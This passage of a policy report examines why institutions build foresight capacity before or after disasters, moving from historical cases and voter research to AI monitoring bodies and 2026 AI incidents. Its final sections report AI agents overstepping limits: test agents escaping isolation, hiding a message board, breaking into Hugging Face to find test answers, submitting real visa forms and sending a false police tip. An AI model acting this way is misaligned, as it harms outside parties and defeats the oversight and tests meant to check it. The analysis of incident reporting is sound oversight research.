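| Low cost to powerful interests | Yes, at first | No, but DuPont could gain | No, but the payers protected themselves | Yes |
| A visible event elsewhere | No, only the vaccine near miss | The hole, partway through | Small failures | The comet on Jupiter |

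None of these features appears in full in all four cases. A date or a probability helps officials decide how much to spend, but biologists wrote strict rules without either. Low cost comes closest to a common factor, if it includes burdens that people have good reason to accept. A bank that repaired its own computers got most of the benefit, and the scientists at Asilomar feared that the government would impose harsher rules if they didn't write their own.

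In each of these cases, an existing organisation took on the work and could already influence the people whose cooperation it needed. The NIH could withhold grants, and bank examiners could order repairs. UNEP had no such power, but a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to control. NASA needed nobody's consent to search the sky.

These features are not enough on their own. Before 2004, tsunami warning in the Indian Ocean had a small group of experts, a low cost, no powerful opponents, a long record of disasters in the Pacific and the backing of an existing international body, but it still came too late. There was no expected date or agreed probability for a tsunami, and no body could make governments pay. That might explain the delay, but recombinant DNA, where the capacity did come first, had no agreed probability either, and with so few cases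 we can find a difference to fit almost any theory.

We also can't infer from four well-known successes how often institutions build foresight capacity early, because failures with the same features are harder to find and nobody has counted them. The four cases don't show that early capacity usually prevents harm, either. The evidence that it did is strong only for ozone, where scientists measured the damage and then saw it slow as CFC levels fell.

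## Why building usually waits: the argument and its weak points

Biologists, bank examiners and astronomers prepared for some dangers before a disaster, but most of the institutions in the historical record, from the IEA to the tsunami warning system in the Indian Ocean, came after one. A common explanation for the delay runs like this:

1. Officials can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. A sudden disaster is what usually moves a neglected problem to the top.
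3. Voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster more than for preventing one.
4. Prevention imposes costs now on groups organised enough to object, while nobody can see the disasters it averts.
5. Governments therefore build capacity after the shock.

Some of these claims have much better support than others, and recent research has been hardest on the one about voters.

### Attention and the policy window

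The best-known account of how problems reach the top of the agenda comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams of activity that mostly run separately: the problem stream (conditions that people want the government to fix), the policy stream (proposals that specialists have worked out) and the politics stream (elections, interest groups and the public mood). When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly, and people who have been waiting with a proposal can attach it to the problem.

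The IEA fits this account well, because James Akins's proposal for an organisation of oil-consuming countries made no progress until the 1973 embargo gave politicians a reason to take it up.

Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that specialists can work on many problems in parallel, while the wider political system takes them one at a time. A disaster can move a problem from the specialists to the politicians, and two disasters close together are more likely to do so than one. The transport experts Kingdon interviewed mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after an airliner collided with a small plane over San Diego and another crashed in Chicago eight months later.

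But in Kingdon's account, a window can open without a disaster. A worsening statistic or a bad evaluation of an existing programme can be enough, much as rejected credit cards and failed tests were before the year 2000. Specialists can also build some things without waiting for politicians, as the scientists who started ProMED did. Attention doesn't guarantee action, either. A German parliamentary committee put the analysis of a SARS-like pandemic on its agenda three times, and little followed.

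### What Congress did after disasters

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) studied how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured how much attention each problem received after an event, compared that with the deaths, damage and number of people affected, and looked at who testified.

The clearest effect came after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, after bills on oil spills had been stuck there for fourteen years. Following the spill, environmental groups testified more often and mentioned particular spills by name, while oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general.

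After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the nuclear industry testified more. The accident did no visible damage, so the industry could present it as proof that its backup systems worked. Opinion on nuclear power was already polarised, and the accident had less concrete results in Congress. Birkland also warns against attributing the decline of American nuclear power to the accident, since that decline was well under way five years earlier.

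Earthquakes and hurricanes also differed. Seismologists and engineers had formed a lasting community that used each earthquake to press for research and safer buildings. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and hearings after a hurricane were mostly about relief.

Many disasters change very little. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, while experience accumulated over several events did. The theory is also somewhat circular. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. If we call only the successful ones focusing events, they will seem to precede every reform.

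Birkland later criticised his early theory as too mechanistic. He had assumed that a disaster makes its causes clearer and that officials then learn from it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later. A shock can therefore lead to a great deal of new law without creating the capacity that would have detected the danger.

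### Do voters punish prevention?

The main evidence that voters don't reward prevention comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They sorted federal spending in the three years before each election into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training. Their model, slightly simplified, was:

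president's party's vote share = *a* × relief + *b* × preparedness + *c* × damage + *d* × its previous share + county effect + year effect

The model measures spending and damage as logarithms of dollars per person. The county effect controls for permanent differences between places, and the year effect for national conditions. The model therefore tests whether the president's party did better in a county when that county received more spending than usual.

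Disaster relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on them. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to vote share, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

However, relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it met shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore prefer private payments to public works, whatever the timing. The data can hardly separate this explanation from one based on timing, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

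Healy and Malhotra are also the source of the much-repeated claim that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15. They reached it in four steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
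3. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 saved per dollar within one four-year cycle.
4. Later savings count for less, because money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the works wear out at 6% a year. Together these shrink each cycle's saving by a factor of about 1.48. Adding up all the future cycles gives $7.37 ÷ 0.48, or about $15.

Given the standard error in the first step, the figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and if governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less than the average. And it measures savings from things like levees and fire training, so we can't use it to value a foresight unit.

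Studies elsewhere partly support this. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French mayors were less likely to win re-election after a natural disaster, and that voters did not reward prevention plans even though the plans protected town budgets. In Brazil, voters rewarded the president's party for both prevention and relief spending after a drought, but more reliably for relief. Relief doesn't always win votes, either. Herbert Hoover ran the relief effort after the Mississippi flood of 1927, which provided unprecedented amounts of aid, and *Disasters and Elections* estimates that his vote share the next year fell by more than 10 percentage points in the affected counties.

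Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that none of this measures what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% preferred to prioritise prevention and 20% relief. Most Republicans and most people who distrusted the government also favoured prevention. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending more on relief.

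Favouring prevention in a survey has no consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022 they found 11 state referendums that legislatures had called purely on disaster prevention. Voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-called referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. For example, experts called the danger of flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control.

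The two studies can both be right, because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, while few voters in the elections Healy and Malhotra studied would have known what their county had received for flood control. Politicians may also misread the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports surveys of state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief.

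Voters may also have good reason to resist spending on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. A corrupt politician can profit from a dam that nobody needs, so extra spending on prevention makes voters suspicious. Rational voters in the model punish that spending, even though they know that the government spends too little on prevention.

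Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested this kind of doubt in a part of southern Malawi that floods almost every year. In each of six rounds, participants chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament, who varied at random in what they had done about floods and whether it had worked. Participants preferred candidates who had tried to provide relief over those who had tried to prepare. But when they learned that the preparation had worked, they valued it about as much as relief that had worked, and they seemed to trust preparation more after seeing it succeed repeatedly. Hartmann found no sign that fear of corruption explained their doubts. Voters who expect a flood defence to fail need evidence that it works, and politicians can provide that evidence only if somebody measures whether it does.

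### Who pays, and who notices

The claim about organised opposition is well supported where prevention means regulating an industry. Oil-spill bills stalled for fourteen years, and chemical companies fought limits on CFCs until some of them saw a profit in the replacements. Even after a disaster, opponents know that the pressure for change won't last, so they try to delay action until the alarm fades and people start asking what the remedy will cost.

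Preparation also looks like waste when little harm follows, as it did to critics of the Y2K computer repairs and the 2009 swine flu response. That can make the next round harder to fund.

Organised opposition explains late regulation much better than late monitoring, because a body that only watches for danger costs very little and orders nobody to do anything. Opposition becomes relevant to monitoring when the body demands private data or reports something that powerful people don't want to hear, as the Office of Technology Assessment did on missile defence.

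### Why officials discount correct warnings

Even when a foresight body exists and its warning arrives, the people who receive it may not act. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor is the classic account of one reason. American intelligence had good evidence of a coming Japanese attack, but only in hindsight did it stand out from the mass of reports that pointed elsewhere. Readers of the BIS's long list of dangers in 2007 had the same difficulty.

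Past false alarms are another reason institutions wait. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people, other things equal, in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Later surveys of how people respond to tornado warnings have had more mixed results. Officials can also learn the wrong lesson when a threat fails, as oil policymakers did after the 1967 embargo.

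The political scientist Alexander George and his co-author Jane Holl (1997) studied the gap between warning and response in diplomacy. They argued that better intelligence often wouldn't close it, because a leader who accepts a warning then has to make a difficult or unpopular decision, and asking for more information is easier.

Ignoring a warning that turns out to be right can even be reasonable. As a rough rule, an official should act when:

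chance that the warning is right > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent

Suppose evacuating a town costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if a flood came. Evacuation makes sense if the chance of a flood is above 5%. If only one in 25 warnings of this kind has been right, the chance is 4%, and an official who decides not to evacuate has made a defensible choice, even if the flood comes. Historians who later find the warning in the files ask why nobody listened, but they rarely check how many similar warnings were wrong.

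The same rule shows why it helps to decide in advance what action a warning will trigger. Putting a night crew on duty might cost $20,000 and prevent $10 million of harm, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of that harm is above 0.2%. Astronomers apply the same logic when they spend more telescope time on an asteroid that has a small chance of hitting Earth.

### When a shock does produce an institution

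Since many shocks lead to nothing, the argument also needs to say which ones lead to new institutions. The Option Space compared several disasters and proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

- An existing body has the expertise and standing to bring countries together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
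- A technical or legal solution is ready.

The table applies these conditions to five shocks. The Option Space discussed all of them except the oil embargo and the Indian Ocean tsunami. The scores are judgements.

| Shock | Existing body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No treaty |
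| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in 5 months |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partial | Treaty in 64 months, not yet in force |
| Oil embargo, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Treaty in 13 months |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interim warnings in 4 months, no treaty |

The conditions fit the two new cases fairly well, though the tsunami shows that countries can cooperate quickly without a treaty. The dispute over whether Covid came from an animal or a laboratory shows how an unclear cause can hinder cooperation. But anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, and "aligned interests" comes close to meaning that governments were willing to agree. The Option Space calls the list a rough map and not a predictive model.

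Countries can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors and decided to close the rest, while the United States kept its reactors running and ordered extra safety equipment. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement. In 2002 it had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, which a later government relaxed only months before the accident, so its politicians could return to a familiar plan.

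*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, examines such differences after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The reforms in its case studies range from cosmetic changes to stricter rules and reorganised agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country already has and on which explanation of the crisis wins the political argument. The book therefore considers permanent expert bodies that would investigate crises as the NTSB investigates air accidents. Such a body can start work at once, before Congress has passed a law based on proposals that predate the crisis.

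### How much the argument explains

The argument is strongest for capacity that needs a new law, a large budget or sacrifices from a powerful industry. Oil stocks, bank capital rules and the nuclear conventions all came after a shock. The argument also helps explain the cycle of panic and neglect, because funding that rises with public attention tends to fall when attention fades. After Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though the two questions differed slightly.

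The argument works less well for capacity that an existing organisation can build with its own money and authority, as the NIH did when it wrote rules for recombinant DNA. Scarce attention is the only part of the argument that helps explain why tsunami warnings, which were cheap and uncontroversial, came so late to the Indian Ocean, though the poverty of many countries there may have mattered too.

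The argument does little to explain failures inside organisations that already had the data and the power to act. The behaviour of voters and lobbyists doesn't explain why Federal Reserve examiners moved slowly on Silicon Valley Bank, or why the FAA left a helicopter route in place after years of near misses.

The argument also does not show that officials gain anything by waiting for a shock, because the quick responses of 1974, 1986 and 2005 all drew on work that specialists had done beforehand.

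## AI: the monitoring bodies that existed before the incidents of 2026

Several bodies were already monitoring AI before July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems during a security test. By 1 July, Britain and the United States had institutes that tested new models, the European Union had an office to oversee its AI law, and California required developers to report serious incidents. Two international groups of scientists were reviewing the evidence on AI. Most of these bodies were less than three years old, and most could see only what frontier developers chose to show them.

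### The British and American institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up that spring with £100 million. Ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. More than 100 technical staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before release. The institute publishes much of its research. But no act of parliament established it, so a minister could close it without parliament's approval, and developers give it access voluntarily.

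The AI Security Institute is close to the people who make decisions, but the events described here came after the July breach, so they don't count towards what Britain had beforehand. In September 2026 the institute's vice-chair also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). On 29 November the institute wrote directly to the prime minister, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

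The US Commerce Department also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the agency that sets technical standards. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden had signed an order that used a 1950 law on defence production to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Britain had no such requirement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the American institute has since depended on voluntary agreements, as the British one does.

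The US center is also much smaller than the British institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million.

### The American centre's decline

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center continued to test models and publish some of the results, including a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the standards agency has been acting director since then.

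The centre had stopped publishing before the July breach. On 10 June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop releasing assessments of leading models. Congress began asking why in August. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

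Some of CAISSI's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the partnership. But according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing arrangements to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two had reached in September.

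On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the centre were asked this autumn to report informally to an office of the White House.

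Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. There is precedent for both views. Singapore's foresight teams gained influence by working near the prime minister, while IMF staff censored themselves when they wrote about the fund's largest shareholders. The critics have the stronger case for now, because the centre no longer publishes the assessments that would let outsiders notice a softened finding. The arrangement is also informal, so staff have no assurance that anyone will respond to a warning. The case for working closer to the president will be stronger if the centre gets a larger budget and starts publishing again.

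### Laws that make developers report

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives officials more power than either institute has. The European Commission set up its AI Office early that year to oversee general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the office had more than 125 staff by 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines and states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to a comparison of several countries' rules (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

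Companies that follow the code also sort the risks of their models into tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. In principle, these estimates give officials time to prepare.

These duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines started only on 2 August 2026. The Act's most promising link between a warning and a decision took effect that same day. It allows a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can then decide whether to investigate. On 1 July 2026, developers already had to report to the office, but it could not yet punish them for failing to do so.

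California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It is also one of the few laws that cover models developers use only internally. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from such models, by default every three months.

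The law's definition of an incident is narrower. It covers the following:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

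A control incident in which nobody is hurt and the model deceives nobody can therefore fall outside the definition. That excludes many near misses, which aviation's reporting system was designed to collect. The emergency office had also produced no reports by July, because its first yearly summary of incidents is due in 2027.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in early 2026. It creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, but its duties begin only in January 2027.

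| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applied on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, but without fines |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; otherwise 15 days | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT | 72 hours | No |

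Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law covers too few developers. It selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, which are a poor guide to what an agent can do once it has tools. It also relies on developers to notice trouble, but they can't see what people do with open models they have downloaded. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A student created the Morris worm of 1988, and the next worm might also come from a student rather than a large company. Matias and Zhang want incident reports from everyone who supplies or deploys a model, and a cheaper way to file them.

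### China's emergency plans

China planned for AI emergencies before one occurred. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a field that needs monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued a guide for companies that run generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and follows the four stages that Chinese officials use for natural disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. It also recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

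China's government has a stronger right to data than the British and American governments do. Under rules from August 2023, companies must register any public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment before releasing it. But they pass partly by showing that the model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's binding rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

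The more relevant thresholds are voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing-based group Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" for early warnings about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and "red lines" that no model should cross. The developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such tests compulsory. Until regulators do so, China has a general emergency system that includes AI, but lacks serious capacity for the dangers that most worry frontier-model researchers.

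### Recording incidents and looking ahead

A body that counts past incidents can find patterns, but it will usually detect a danger only after it has caused an incident. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which opened in November 2023, finds events by scanning the news, so it misses whatever happens inside a company until a journalist reports it. The AI Incident Database, an independent collection that has taken reports from the public since 2020, has much the same limitation.

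The two expert panels look further ahead. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February. The panel's first report was due in July 2026. Both groups work mainly from published research. They can't demand a company's records, and governments don't have to respond to them.

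METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has looked more closely than either panel at what developers do internally. It started as a project at another research group and became independent in 2023. In January 2025 it warned that models can be dangerous before a company releases them, so testing just before release is not enough. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

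METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026. That is seven times what the American centre gets in a year, though donors may pay it over a longer period. METR is also working with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR did its most important foresight work so far after the July breach, when Anthropic invited it to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR had about 11 weeks, from August to October, and took no payment for the work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its researchers studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

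*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the models may be improving more slowly at messier work.

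If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out roughly. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The starting point is:

pace of progress = growth in computing power + growth from better methods

Suppose computing power and better methods each contribute 1 unit, for a total of 2. To reach 4 while computing power still contributes 1, better methods must contribute 3, so they have to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup. Cotra assumes methods improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times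 as much.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about 12 times, but such self-reports are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. That helps, but outsiders can't check the removed evidence, so they still have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

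The missing evidence matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that depends on it. The company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Shortly before the review appeared, Anthropic told investors that it might soon cross the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic therefore set the threshold, held the data and decided when it had crossed the threshold.

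Anthropic has a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since publishing its methods could speed up the race that worries METR. Information can also leak from outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic could keep its methods from competitors and still show them to the government, as banks do with their supervisors. METR saw Anthropic's data only because the company invited it in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

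### Scores on 1 July 2026

These scores are judgements, like those for the older foresight bodies. They cover only what was working on 1 July, and only in relation to the dangers of frontier models.

| Body | Mandate | Right to data | Lasting staff and money | Regular product | Route to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Partial, no law | No, voluntary | Yes, so far | Yes | Partial |
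| US centre | Partial, no law | No, voluntary | Partial, small and unstable | No, publication stopped | Partial |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Partial, no penalties yet | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| California's emergency office | Yes | Yes, for defined incidents and summaries | Yes, an existing agency | No, first report due in 2027 | Partial |
| New York's DIGIT | Not yet in force | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
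| China's emergency system | Partial, general | Partial, public services | Yes, existing agencies | Partial | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Partial | No | Yes, so far | Yes | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Partial | No | Partial | Yes | No |
| UN panel | Yes | No | Too new to tell | Not yet | Partial |
| METR | No, private | No, by invitation | Yes, from donors | Yes | No |

No body passed all five tests. The British institute had the best staff and product, but California had a firmer right to data. When the July breach happened, New York's office was only an announcement and the others had partial capacity. The EU would have scored much better in August, when its enforcement powers began.

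### Whether ChatGPT was the shock

These bodies existed before the incidents of 2026, but they may have needed an earlier event, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, Britain and the United States had founded their institutes, President Biden had signed the reporting order, the OECD had opened its monitor and governments had commissioned Bengio's report. Few institutions created after an oil or banking crisis appeared that quickly, and so many governments probably would not have acted at once if ChatGPT had flopped.

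ChatGPT's release also looks much like a focusing event, because it was sudden and officials and the public learned of it at the same time. But Birkland's definition also requires that the event cause harm or reveal the possibility of it. The release mainly revealed that a computer could write fluent text, and people disagreed widely about how dangerous that was. Calling it a shock would extend the term to any product that worries governments.

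Some of the work also predates ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database dates from 2020, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and China had rules for recommendation algorithms by March 2022. ChatGPT did change the AI Act. The original proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and negotiators settled most of those duties after ChatGPT's release. The two American state laws fit the theory less well. They came about three years after the release, and California's followed a long argument over a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

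ChatGPT opened what Kingdon called a policy window for researchers who had worried about advanced AI for years. The closest parallel is the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994, which drew attention to a search that astronomers had already proposed. Under the dating rule, most of these monitoring bodies were therefore created because of argument, with help from a visible event that harmed few people.

Capacity built before any disaster may be easier to dismantle, since politicians have nothing to remind them why they wanted it. The American government gave up its right to developers' safety data about two years after ChatGPT appeared. A change of president explains that at least as well as fading attention does, but the British institute kept its staff and budget after a change of government there.

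## AI: what the incidents of 2026 set off

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their own models, and by December governments had responded with investigations, a lawsuit, voluntary guidance and several proposals. Five months is a short time to build an institution (NASA's system for reporting aviation mistakes opened 16 months after the crash that prompted it), but it is long enough to see how the existing monitoring bodies coped and which new measures have any power.

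### The breach of Hugging Face

To test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave messages for each other and reach the internet, and some looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers.

The break-in did not improve the agents' test scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating, and partly to agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

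The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Agents with that much access could have done far more damage, so the breach was a near miss. It was also a shock because it showed that large harm was possible, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

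OpenAI had earlier warnings of its own. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the system and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. Agents had built a new one by 8 July. The warning had not reached the people who most needed it, as had also happened at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island.

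### How long disclosure took

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) announced its part on 21 July.

Some of the later cases did little harm but took much longer to become public. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. In another Anthropic test, a model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026)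 reports both cases, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the delays at Google and in a second OpenAI case.

| Incident | Known delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 8 days until OpenAI noticed, 2 more until it told the public |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare statistics portal | A month between discovery and telling the government |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | Nearly two months until Google told the public |
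| Anthropic model's false police tip | About two months until Anthropic noticed, then a week or two until it told the police |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | About five months for the first, one to two months for the other 19 |

OpenAI reported the Australian breach by emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised for how it handled the case. Google told the public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

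The police tip shows the limits of a reporting deadline. Most deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a 72-hour reporting rule would have cut the delay by about a week but not shortened the first two months. Only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened those months.

### How the existing channels performed

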